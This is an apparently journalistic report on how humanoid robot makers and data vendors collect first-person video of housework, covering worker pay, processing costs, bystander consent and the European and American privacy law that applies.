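Figure began collecting data from homes without putting robots in them. In September 2025, it announced a partnership with Brookfield, an asset manager with more than 100,000 residential units. People in Brookfield's buildings film from their own viewpoint as they move around and do things, and Figure trains its robots on the video.

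Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports as a first result that a robot trained only on such video could walk through cluttered rooms in response to requests such as "go to the fridge". Walking suits this method because the model only has to output how fast to move forwards and sideways and how fast to turn. Software can work these speeds out from how the picture shifts as the wearer walks. Finger movements are harder to recover, since the hand often hides the fingers and video doesn't show how hard they press. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robots learned better from human video when their earlier training on robot data was more varied, so a maker may still need a lot of robot data.

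The number of homes filmed is uncertain. Sacra's investor research report *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* claims that the deal with Brookfield gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes. Figure's announcement uses that number only for the size of Brookfield's holdings. Figure may have filmed in only a small fraction of them.

Figure also does not explain who appears in the recordings. It describes the video as "collected passively" while people go about their activities in real Brookfield homes. Those people could be tenants or workers hired to act out chores in empty flats. Recording in empty flats would raise few privacy problems, but the flats would lack much of the clutter that makes lived-in homes useful.

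A property owner can let a camera crew into a vacant flat but can't consent to filming on behalf of tenants in an occupied one. Some tenants may not feel free to refuse a request from their landlord, and Brookfield has a financial interest in the filming because it invested in Figure. The two announcements don't mention tenants' consent, payment or the right to refuse. Figure may have had permission from everyone it filmed, but outsiders can't check what it asked for.

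Under Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026), anyone who uses its services consents to the collection and disclosure of their information. This wording hardly covers a flatmate who has never used them. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Figure may collect photos and videos of users and their surroundings and share them with service providers, a term broad enough to include an annotation vendor.

Figure also pays people to film their work through an app, which it launched quietly in about April 2026 and released publicly that August under the name Index. In *Introducing Index*, Figure invites households to book a contributor to help with chores. The visitor films the work from a first-person view, according to 凤凰网's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) ("Figure officially launches Index"). For the household, this resembles a session with a NEO operator, except that the worker is there in person. Figure's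 human analysts also check samples of the uploads for fraud, so the visitor may not be the only person who sees the home.

### Sunday's gloves and other home robots

Sunday, another company developing a home robot, collects demonstrations from people wearing special gloves. Sacra's *Home Robots as Data Engines* reports more than 1,000 gloves in more than 500 households, about one pair per household. The figures are second-hand, and Sacra doesn't describe what participants agreed to.

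Gloves can record finger movements that are hard to recover from ordinary video, without the expense of a robot in every home. The wearer decides when to put them on, and no operator watches live. The household's exposure depends mostly on whether a camera also records the surroundings. An annotator could learn very little about who lives there from finger positions alone, but training a model to clear a table requires some view of the table.

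Other makers may need live operators for longer than 1X expects to. The chief executive of Zeroth, another humanoid maker, said in January 2026 that teleoperation in the home will be necessary for safety, Token Runner reports. Operators who handle emergencies must stay on call for as long as the robot is in use, even after it has learned its chores and no longer needs operators to teach it. Emergencies can't wait for a scheduled appointment, so owners would probably have to give permission in advance.

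### Whether customers trade privacy for a better robot

Børnich justifies the arrangement by saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." NEO's buyers know what they are accepting with the remote operator better than anyone in the earlier cases did. News reports at the launch discussed the remote workers prominently, and a customer who books a session should expect an operator to connect.

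Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the self-driving car company Cruise and is now building a home robot, thinks consumers trade privacy for convenience more readily than critics expect. The Robot Report cites his examples of Airbnb and Uber, which became popular despite early privacy worries. These examples show that people will let strangers into their lives for convenience, but they are weaker evidence about consent to the use of home recordings for training, because NEO owners can't see the annotators the way Uber passengers can see their driver. Buyers also can't consent for a visiting friend, and a partner who objects may have been overruled.

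The trade is less direct than Børnich suggests. A company would struggle to improve its robot without any customer data, but no single customer's data matters much. If one of 10,000 participating households opts out, 1X loses about 0.01% of the recordings, and that household still gets the next software update. It mainly loses the chance that the model will learn the quirks of its kitchen. Physical Intelligence matched its control model on four chores with data from about a hundred locations, so 1X could probably start with paid volunteers. Capturing rare accidents would take many more homes, though.

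Daring Fireball doubts that customers will get anything in return, calling NEO a scam and predicting that 1X will never achieve practical autonomy with it. That looks too pessimistic given what other household robots have done since. But early buyers still take a risk, because they hand over recordings of their homes now in exchange for abilities that may arrive late.

It seems possible to use NEO without contributing training data or letting remote operators see into the home, but the robot is then much less useful. An owner who opts out of training but still books operators can have laundry done, though a stranger will see it. An owner who also refuses operators has only the tasks NEO can do alone. At launch, 1X listed these as opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights, which is little for a $20,000 robot.

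If robots were more autonomous, owners could more easily refuse remote help, and the recordings used to train the robots need not come from customers. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a robot on tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels, and collected no training data there, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and had its robot sit housework exams in each"). Training first on video from Figure's filming app raised the rate of complete success from 9% to 56%. At that rate, an owner would still want help with nearly half the attempts, and the loss of privacy has shifted to the households where people filmed the chores.

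## People paid to film their own housework

Figure built its filming app after trying to buy video. When it launched the app publicly, it said vendors could not supply the amount, variety or quality it wanted. Many other robot developers do buy video, and a trade developed in 2025 and 2026 to supply them. Workers wear a camera while they cook, wash up or fold laundry, and a vendor then checks, cuts, labels and sells the video. Unlike most people in the earlier cases, the person filming knows the camera is on and is paid for the recording. Relatives and visitors may not know it is on and usually earn nothing.

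### Who collects the video, and how much

Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, California, has about 4,000 people filming in homes in 71 countries. They send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. That averages about 40 hours per person, close to the 10 hours a week that Micro1 expects as a minimum.

Other companies give much larger figures. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup founded by two former Meta researchers, says its network recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in one month of testing, and it wants 10 million by March 2027. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) also reports that the company has raised $16 million. At $5 per recorded hour, that month's wages would have used nearly a third of the money. Customers may have covered the cost, or Memories.ai may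 not pay for every hour it counts.

Figure reported in August 2026 that its app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. The app had about 44,000 active contributors a week, so they would have uploaded an average of about an hour each per day. This seems plausible for people who film as a part-time job.

In China, the online retailer JD.com is working with the city government of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of video over two years. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" film their own chores, and JD.com eventually wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part, Rest of World reported. If all 600,000 did, they would need to film an average of about 17 hours each to reach the target. Much of the video will show warehouses, shops and farms instead of homes.

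Some housework footage is filmed in studios, which keeps private homes out of the data. Objectways, a data annotation company with workers in India, has people do chores in fake furnished apartments. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) reports that the company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give clients some variety. Filming in a second home would add more. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that job listings in China offer similar work at company training sites.

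The companies' totals are hard to compare. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("At ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"), points out that the hours a worker records, the hours a platform approves and the hours a customer accepts often differ. Companies usually publish the largest figure or don't specify which one they mean.

### Equipment and instructions

The simplest equipment is the worker's own phone in a headband, which the vendor Deccan Experts describes on its recruiting page, *Get paid for everyday chores at home*. Other companies provide special cameras. Memories.ai makes one that weighs under 45 grams and attaches by magnet to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. Instawork, an American staffing app, lends some workers five cameras for the head, chest and both wrists, according to Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*.

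Memories.ai's chief executive told Shao that developers ask for wrist footage because a head-mounted camera might miss the exact moment a finger touches a cup.

Workers have to keep their hands in view, and some platforms want each chore in one continuous take. Instawork's workers also need steady lighting and no reflective surfaces, which is difficult in an ordinary kitchen because taps, kettles and oven doors reflect light. Another vendor, Claru, asks for scenes of 15 to 45 minutes in real homes, "not staged perfection", in its advertisement *Household Chores Video Capture* (2026). A vendor that enforces rules about light and reflections more strictly will get less footage of ordinary, messy homes.

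In March 2026, the delivery company DoorDash began testing an app that pays couriers to film tasks. TechCrunch's *DoorDash launches a new 'Tasks' app that pays couriers to submit videos* describes one task in which a courier wears a body camera, washes at least five dishes and holds each clean dish in the picture for a few seconds. A robot trained to copy this footage exactly would also learn to hold up each dish, so the task makes more sense for testing whether a model can interpret what a video shows. Bloomberg's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) reports that DoorDash and its partners will use the footage to evaluate their models.

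Customers for this data have become more demanding. Yao Maoqing runs Mifeng (觅蜂科技), a Chinese data company that the robot maker AgiBot spun off in 2026. In *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* ("45 yuan an hour: the data gig worker is here"), 张 (2026) reports that Yao said early customers accepted video from phones and sports cameras. Mifeng now counts data as valid only if the action has a practical purpose, the frame rate is stable, the recorded positions are accurate enough to check, and the scenes are varied.

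### What an hour of filming pays

On the same day in May 2026, Claru advertised the same job at $15 an hour in the United States and $5 an hour in India, the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam. Labour costs explain some of the gap, but buyers also value footage of American homes more. About 90% of Objectways' customers are in the United States, and they expect Americans to buy household robots first, so some will pay for footage of American kitchens even though American wages can be three times as high.

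Rates also differ within a country. Instawork pays roughly $13 to $25 an hour and up to $50 for some recordings. A listing on the job site Handshake offers Americans $7.25 for the first hour of video each day, $8 for the second and $9 for each hour after that. The first rate equals the federal minimum wage, but pay is based on the length of the video rather than the time spent making it. If four hours of video took five hours to make, including setup, the worker would get $33.25, or $6.65 an hour.

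The lowest-paying platforms earn a casual user almost nothing. A Wired reporter who tried several of them made $1 from one called Kled after uploading the required 100 items, according to a summary by AI Directory.

Workers earn much less than the advertised rate if the vendor rejects a lot of their video and doesn't pay for it. Objectways finds only about half of its contractors' footage usable. Instawork doesn't pay for footage it rejects, so if it rejected the same share, a worker offered $20 an hour would earn $10.

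易 tested this at Mifeng in October 2026. At an event in August, staff had quoted 45 yuan (about $7) an hour. The app's basic rate was 20 yuan per approved hour. A worker could reach 45 only with the highest daily bonus, which depends on how much of their video is approved. 易 filmed about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform approved a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

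Workers also rent the camera, for at least a week at a time. The rent was 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. Suppose someone films for four hours a day and Mifeng approves three of them, roughly the share in 易's test:

| Pay per approved hour | Rent per day | Left after rent | Per hour filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan | 39 yuan | 21 yuan | 5.25 yuan |
| 20 yuan | 19 yuan | 41 yuan | 10.25 yuan |
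| 45 yuan | 39 yuan | 96 yuan | 24 yuan |
| 45 yuan | 19 yuan | 116 yuan | 29 yuan |

Three approved hours may not be enough for the top bonus, so the last two rows could overstate earnings. Someone earning the basic rate and paying the full rent would lose money on a day when they filmed for only an hour.

DoorDash shows couriers the pay before they accept a task. DoorDash (2026) launched the app only in parts of the United States, leaving out California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle. It gave no reason, but New York City and Seattle both set minimum pay for app-based delivery work, which may have been a factor.

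### Where the rest of the money goes

Paying the person who films is a small part of the cost. An industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, for a total of 600 to 800 yuan (roughly $90 to $120), according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026).

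Gao Bo, who films her chores in Shandong province for 20 yuan an hour, would receive about 3% of that. The comparison is loose because the expert is anonymous and Gao's employer may have quite different costs. The other 80 yuan of the capture cost presumably pays for cameras, recruitment, middlemen and video that fails the first check. 易 reports that an order may pass through several layers of subcontractors before it reaches the person who films.

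To prepare the video, Figure's software first discards recordings with technical faults or the wrong content. After the fraud checks, it removes segments that closely resemble ones Figure already has, and balances the rest so that a few popular chores don't dominate. Figure says 1,000 hours of its data cover 116 environments, an average of about nine hours in each. Gao films for six hours a day in one flat, so she would pass that average on her second day.

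The next job, for customers who need it, is to work out how the hands moved. A camera on somebody's head moves too, and software has to separate the two movements:

hand position in the room = camera position + R × hand position relative to the camera

R is the rotation that describes which way the camera faces. Suppose the wearer leans 5 cm towards a mug 40 cm straight ahead while their hand rests on it. The hand gets closer to the camera, so without the correction, the software would record that the hand had moved 5 cm towards the wearer's face. A robot trained on this would pull the mug towards itself. At 30 frames a second, the software must make this correction 108,000 times per hour of video, and it must also estimate the position of any finger hidden from the camera.

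Memories.ai then annotates the video using models that label actions and tie each description to a specific moment, so that a customer can search for "opens a jar". Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which works with the company, told Shao that people still need to review cases where the hands move only slightly, something hides the object, or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins.

A cost of 600 yuan per hour of video for all this isn't implausible. EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the kitchen collection described earlier, has about 900 labelled actions per hour. At that density, a vendor would spend about 0.67 yuan on each action, including hand tracking and checking the result.

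### Buyers and resale

The sale prices that 易 found don't match the expert's costs. Footage made without a robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China, and recordings of teleoperated robots sell for 500 to 1,000. A vendor that spends 700 yuan on an hour of footage and sells it once for 300 loses 400 yuan.

The two sets of figures probably describe different products. Some buyers want large amounts of raw video for the first phase of training and will do most of the preparation themselves. Others want exact hand movements for a particular robot. A vendor can also spread its costs across several buyers if it is allowed to sell them the same hour of video. For example, five buyers paying 140 yuan each would cover a cost of 700 yuan.

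Vendors usually can't resell footage made to a custom order. ChinaTalk reported that buyers may specify the lighting, background and particular movements, and that exclusive intellectual property terms can stop the vendor from offering the footage to anyone else. Even without such terms, a second buyer may want different chores, or cameras on the wrists instead of the head.

The vendor also carries the risk that a customer will reject a batch after the vendor has paid for filming and labelling. If the customer accepts 80% of the hours, each accepted hour costs the vendor 875 yuan instead of 700. ChinaTalk described the vendors as having little bargaining power. Robot makers, in turn, complained to Yicai that the data they receive varies in quality (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026).

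Vendors seldom name their customers. Memories.ai says it supplies three of the five leading AI laboratories as well as robotics developers, but says confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming them. In China, Mifeng has announced work with Tencent's robotics laboratory and Ant Group's robot company.

Demand has made some vendors grow very quickly. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that has people film themselves cooking and cleaning, went from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue within a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights"). Two forecasts for the wider trade deserve little trust, because neither is based on reliable statistics about what buyers spend now. A Chinese brokerage cited by 易 expects sales of first-person video for robots to reach 102.8 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in 2030. Market research firms cited by Yang expect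 at least $10 billion by then for data collection and labelling.

### Other people in the home

A worker who films at home can choose the time, close the bathroom door and put letters in a drawer. Deccan Experts also has workers check their clips before submitting them, so they can hold back a clip if something went wrong. Neither iRobot's testers nor the owners of Meta's glasses had such an easy way to review what strangers would see.

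The rule about visible hands helps too, because a camera pointed down at a worktop records few adult faces. It helps less with small children, whose faces are at about that height. Some platforms tell workers to avoid filming faces altogether, which is sensible but requires someone who is busy cooking to notice when another person walks in. A worker whose pay depends on one unbroken take also has a reason to keep filming.

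TaskVerse, which offers Americans up to $1,400 for filming their routines, promises on its recruiting page, *Turn Your Daily Chores Into Cash*, that "Your privacy is completely protected". No vendor can guarantee this for video from inside a home. The promise is also made to the person wearing the camera, not to a flatmate whose medicine might appear in the video.

Consent is a harder problem when people film in someone else's home. Figure invites contributors to record in their own home or workplace, and for a cleaner or nanny the workplace is a family's house. Its launch announcement doesn't mention asking the employer's permission. In Suqian, workers at a care home for the elderly have worn head cameras on the job. The published report doesn't explain what the residents were told, and some of them may not have been able to give meaningful consent.

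A few companies make the household the customer. Shift, a service from MicroAGI, cleans people's homes for free in exchange for footage. X Square Robot, in China, charged Daniel Wang of Beijing 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit by a humanoid robot and a human housekeeper. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while the housekeeper did most of the chores. Wang told Rest of World that he was comfortable showing his home and felt he had contributed to AI. In both arrangements, a resident has agreed to the recording, but others in the home may not have.

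Shift says software on the camera blurs faces and obscures identifying details before any video leaves the device, so the company should never receive the original. Moneywise cautions that such software makes mistakes, and members of a household can't check the result unless Shift shows them the processed video.

### Ownership and withdrawal

Workers generally sell their footage without learning who will ultimately own it. 易 interviewed a seamstress in a Chinese garment factory, identified as Zhang Li, who gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera and doesn't know where the videos go. People who film at home through a vendor may know that they are training robots, but confidentiality agreements can prevent them from learning the buyer's name.

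The published terms also include little about what happens if someone changes their mind. DoorDash's announcement doesn't cover ownership or withdrawal. Shift's privacy policy doesn't mention whether a household can have its videos removed from training data, according to Developments Today's *A domestic-data grab dressed up as a free service*. Moneywise adds that the footage could be sold to someone else if the company went out of business.

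After a sale, even a vendor willing to help can delete only its own copy. It needs the buyer's cooperation to remove the others, and the buyer may already have trained a model on the video. Footage sold to five companies is much harder to recall than footage sold under an exclusive contract, which only one customer should have. In practice, the person filming has to withdraw a clip before submitting it, which doesn't help a visitor who learns about the camera a week later.

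### Why people take the work

Gao, who is in her fifties, films while looking after her teenage son, which few other jobs would let her do. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she told Rest of World. At 20 yuan an hour, she earns 120 yuan (about $18) for a six-hour day. She would have done some of this housework anyway, but she now cleans so often that her flat is spotless. This means she does some chores only for the camera, and her flat is a less typical home for a robot to learn from.

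Workers often know what the robots are for. Traders at a market in Bengaluru wore camera headbands for 300 rupees an hour, and several were told that the robots might one day do their kind of work. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) quotes Sushmitha, a tailor, who said this "Doesn’t feel okay" but that she was getting paid now. Her consent was better informed than that of most people in this report, though that doesn't show she had a good alternative.

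At a Chinese training site, people queue in pairs to make beds and fold clothes. One data collector there said that once robots did the work, "we'll have to go out and find new jobs again", according to 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* ("I do eight hours of housework a day as fuel for robots").

Replacement is hardly a threat to somebody like Gao, since nobody paid her for housework before. Paid cleaners and housekeepers have more to lose, and they don't share in what Gao earns. A cleaner gains nothing by refusing to film, because thousands of others will supply the video. This is a reason to doubt that individual consent can settle the matter, however well a vendor explains the job. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* quotes a think-tank report's complaint that almost nobody is asking how AI could serve India's 490 million informal workers.

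Conditions are worse for people whose employers make them film. Some Indian factory workers have to film themselves without extra pay, according to Ohio State University's *IPR affiliate Madhumita Dutta quoted in The Guardian* (2026). Workers interviewed for DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) also feared surveillance. A factory worker who takes the camera off may lose the job, whereas someone filming at home would lose an hour's pay.

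People who film chores could lose this income well before robots can do the housework. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the annotation company Labellerr AI, expects human video to remain a priority for three years, but told Yang that better simulation, or software that converts YouTube videos to a first-person view, could replace it. 易 expects fiercer price competition for ordinary chores, which are the easiest footage to supply, while rare tasks and recordings with touch data may fetch more. Buyers still have good reason to want video. Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot model released in November 2026, got 70% of the way through its test tasks on average when trained with all of its first-person video, compared with 50% without any.

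## What people agreed to, and what the law requires

In nearly all of these cases, the person who set up the device, joined the test or took the filming job could have learned that the device would record. They were much less likely to learn that strangers would review the recordings. The table compares the terms at the time of the recordings.

| Case | Recording disclosed? | Human review disclosed? | Vendor or foreign country named? | Could users refuse and keep the main function? | Did others in the home agree? |
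|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri before the 2019 reforms | Requests yes, false activations not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly | Partly | No |
| Roomba test robots | Yes | Not in the agreements testers shared | Unnamed vendors; weaker foreign laws mentioned only to testers outside the US | No | No |
| Ecovacs' improvement programme | In the privacy policy | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No sign of it |
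| Eufy's paid clips | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Possible only in staged clips |
| Ring before 2018 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Meta's glasses | Yes | Voice yes, pictures only in separate terms | Unnamed vendors | Photos yes, assistant no | No |
| NEO | In public, not in the pre-order policy | Operators yes, annotators unclear | Unclear | Only for a few simple chores | No sign of it |
| Paid filming of chores | Yes | Usually implied | Vendor yes, buyer often not | Filming is the job | Rarely documented |

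If a company doesn't tell customers that people may review their recordings, European law requires the company to show that it had a valid ground for using the recordings. In the United States, whoever challenges the company usually has to show that it misled its customers or broke a narrower rule about children, conversations or faces.

### Why human review usually needs consent in Europe

Suppose a household in Belgium asks a smart speaker to turn off the kitchen light, and the maker later wants to send the clip to a reviewer. Two European laws apply. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company reads information from a user's connected device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for whatever the company then does with the clip.

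Europe's national regulators use the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to agree on how to interpret these laws. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) distinguish between answering a request and improving the product. The maker doesn't need consent to send the clip to its server and transcribe it by machine, because it can't carry out the request otherwise. It needs a separate legal basis to have a person correct the transcript and to train a model on the result.

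Under the EDPB's position, a company usually needs consent to use recordings to improve its assistant. The EDPB generally doesn't accept that the customer's contract covers this use, because the assistant already works when it comes out of the box. The GDPR also lets a company use data without asking if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people recorded. But the EDPB says companies can't use the GDPR's legal bases to weaken the protection that the ePrivacy Directive gives to data on a device.

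These guidelines don't bind the courts, and they cover only voice assistants. But the ePrivacy rule applies to connected devices in general, and a photograph from a robot vacuum should presumably need at least as much permission as a four-second sound clip.

### What counts as valid consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Each of these requirements would be hard for at least one company in the table to meet.

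Consent is specific only if people can choose separately for each purpose. The EDPB gives manual review and labelling of transcripts as an example of a purpose that needs its own opt-in. iRobot's general test agreement bundled machine learning with unrelated purposes such as market research, though its unpublished agreements for individual tests may have been more specific. The EDPB had already said in May 2020 that each purpose needs a separate choice, a few months before annotators in Venezuela posted the Roomba pictures.

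Consent isn't informed if the company leaves out something that would change a reasonable person's answer. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said of iRobot's agreement that "even if you do read it, you still don't get clarity". Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland told MIT Technology Review that testers also needed to know how things might go wrong.

Consent fails most clearly in false activations, because a person who doesn't know that a device is recording has not indicated any wish to be recorded. The EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that an accidental activation could count as valid consent. When a reviewer finds such a recording, the company should not use it for any purpose and should immediately delete it and all associated data.

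Engineers would lose useful examples of the detector's mistakes under this rule. Amazon's reviewers had to transcribe such clips, which is plainly incompatible with the guidelines, although the EDPB did not adopt them until two years later. Meta's promise to delete false activations within 90 days of detecting them also falls well short of "immediately". A maker could get much of the same data by playing television programmes to a speaker in a laboratory, as researchers at Northeastern University did, but this would miss some of the sounds of real homes.

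Consent isn't freely given if people who refuse lose a service that could be provided without it. Ecovacs does well by this standard, because its robot still cleans if the owner leaves the improvement programme. Meta's assistant does worse. It needs a picture to identify a plant, but wearers can't use it for this without also letting Meta keep the picture for training, even though identifying the plant doesn't require that.

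People must also be able to withdraw consent. The company then has to stop training on their recordings and delete them, unless it has another valid reason to keep them. The EDPB says the company doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained. The FTC's order against Ring sounds stricter, but the FTC alleged that Ring had never obtained proper consent, while the EDPB was describing people who agreed and later changed their minds.

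### What Europeans should hear about vendors and foreign countries

A company must tell people why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data, and whether it sends the data outside Europe. It can usually describe recipients by category, so it might be able to say "annotation vendors" without naming Sama or Scale AI. "Third parties" is less helpful because it could also mean couriers or advertisers.

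The EDPB says that besides the person who set up the device, companies must inform people who use it without an account and people who set it off by accident, at the latest when the company processes their data. It acknowledges that this could be "especially difficult to fulfil in practice". It also criticises companies that cover a voice assistant, email and social media in one long privacy policy, and gives the example of a 30-page policy that would break the transparency rules.

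The contract between a device maker and an annotation vendor must limit the vendor to the maker's documented instructions and bind its staff to confidentiality. The vendor must delete or return the recordings when the work ends, allow audits, and get the maker's permission before hiring a subcontractor. GIZ heard in Africa that several layers of subcontractors had left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages. In such cases, a maker may also have lost track of who has its recordings.

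Sending recordings abroad requires a further step. If the European Commission has decided that a country protects personal data adequately, the maker can send recordings there much as it would within the EU. Otherwise, the maker usually relies on standard contractual clauses, in which the foreign recipient promises European levels of protection. The maker must also check whether local law would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise.

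A picture taken in a German test home in the fall of 2020 went to iRobot, an American company, and then to a worker in Venezuela. That July, the EU's highest court had struck down the main arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States, and Venezuela had no EU adequacy decision, so iRobot probably needed contractual clauses for both transfers. The German tester had agreed to such transfers, but regulators treat consent to a risky transfer as a narrow exception that doesn't cover routine labelling.

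Regulators also count remote viewing as a transfer. If a worker in Nairobi opens a picture stored in Ireland, the maker is treated as having transferred it to Kenya, even if the file stays on the Irish server. In 2024 the EU and Kenya began talks on an adequacy decision, which would simplify the paperwork. The maker would still need a legal basis for the review.

Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits what the vendor receives even when the other requirements are met. Under the EDPB guidelines, reviewers should get only the data they strictly need, pseudonymised to remove names and other direct identifiers, and their contracts should forbid attempts to identify anyone. Ring's database linking every video to a customer would not have met this standard. Google's reviewers, who searched for people's names online to check the spelling, would also have fallen short unless their contract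 had allowed it.

### The exemption for private households

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data purely for personal or household purposes. Someone wearing Meta's glasses can therefore film a family dinner for their own album without giving the guests a privacy notice. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the device. Once Meta uses footage from that dinner to improve its AI, it has its own duties to the guests, whatever it or its retailers tell wearers about asking permission.

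Owners can also lose the exemption for purely personal activity. In 2014, the EU's highest court held that a Czech man couldn't rely on it for a security camera that also filmed the street. People who film chores for money are probably in a similar position, because selling video of a flatmate is hard to describe as purely personal. The vendor may have most of the legal duties, but filming at home isn't automatically a private matter for the worker.

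### The proposed change for AI training

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. One would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In April 2026, the member states opposed this in a draft compromise, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They then reversed their position, and on 21 October the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement that includes the new article.

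The agreement has not changed the law. It is the member states' position for negotiations with the European Parliament, which is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Given the reversal since April, the current wording may still change.

As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the text, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people recorded, who could object. Sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life, could remain in a training collection only as incidental leftovers. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. An annotator who came across a picture of a couple in bed would presumably have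 found this kind of data.

The campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, thinks the safeguards are nearly worthless. Its *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) argues that the article would presume the company's interest to be the stronger one, and that the right to object already exists. Whether the article would create that presumption depends on how regulators and courts would weigh the competing interests. The right to object does already exist, since the Council text refers to a right that people have today, but it is of little use to a visitor who doesn't know that a recording exists.

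For home devices, the Council's decision about cookies could matter as much as the new article. KIberblick reports that the member states kept the ePrivacy rule requiring consent to read information from a device, with a clearer list of exceptions. These include security, audience measurement and services the user has expressly requested, but not AI training. A manufacturer that collects pictures from a robot vacuum to train AI would therefore still seem to need consent.

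It is harder to say whether the maker can train on a recording it already has because the user asked a question. The maker could argue that it read the device only to answer, which needs no consent, and that the new article then allows it to train on the clip. The EDPB's reasoning suggests otherwise, because the EDPB doesn't let companies use a GDPR basis to avoid the device rule. If the article becomes law without resolving this, companies and regulators will probably fight over how it applies to smart speakers and glasses.

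White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also rejected a narrower definition of personal data. But it added a rule that pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient that can't identify anyone in them. The rule wouldn't exempt an annotation vendor from the GDPR, because companies that process data on someone else's behalf stay covered. It might exempt a robot developer that buys blurred video of housework for its own use.

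### What the FTC can do for American customers

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC relies mostly on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

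The FTC's complaint against Ring shows how the agency applies this to terms of service. From December 2017 to January 2018, Ring described its use of recordings in its privacy policy and made customers tick a box to accept the policy and the terms. The FTC put the word "consent" in quotation marks when describing this box. It contrasted the box with the later document for employees, friends and family, which clearly stated that Ring would review their videos. Because Ring settled, no court decided whether the box was enough, but other companies can see from the complaint that the FTC is skeptical of such boxes.

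Customers can't sue under this law themselves, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. Customers depend on the FTC choosing to act, and in Ring's case that took more than five years.

Children under 13 have stronger protection. If an online service is aimed at them, or its operator knows that a user is under 13, the operator needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's data. When the FTC revised its rules in 2025, it said that disclosing children's data to third parties to train AI generally requires separate consent. A vendor that labels recordings solely for the device maker may not count as a third party. The law covers only data collected online from a child, so it probably offers little protection to the boy whom a test Roomba photographed in a hallway.

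Albert Fox Cahn told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that Americans had no equivalent of Europe's limits on storing data abroad. Since April 2025, however, a Justice Department rule has restricted access from six countries, initially including China and Venezuela, to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. A collection showing the faces of more than 1,000 Americans could fall under the rule. But it is a national security measure and doesn't restrict labelling in Kenya, India or the Philippines.

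### Conversations, faces and the claims of bystanders

Federal wiretap law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's agreement, at least for some private conversations. These rules make false activations legally risky. If a speaker records two guests talking while its owner is in the garden, neither guest has agreed to be recorded.

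These laws usually punish only intentional recording, so a company can argue that a false activation is by definition a mistake. Customers can respond that a company chooses to record those conversations when it sells a detector it knows makes thousands of mistakes a day. The Siri and Google Assistant settlements left that dispute unresolved. California lets victims claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, which helps explain why Apple preferred to settle.

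Wiretap laws protect conversations, so they don't help someone in a photograph. Illinois's biometric law might in some cases. It requires a company to get written permission before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of somebody's face geometry, and people can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as a scan, and it probably still wouldn't after an annotator drew a box labelled "person" on it. The face embeddings that Ring computed might have counted.

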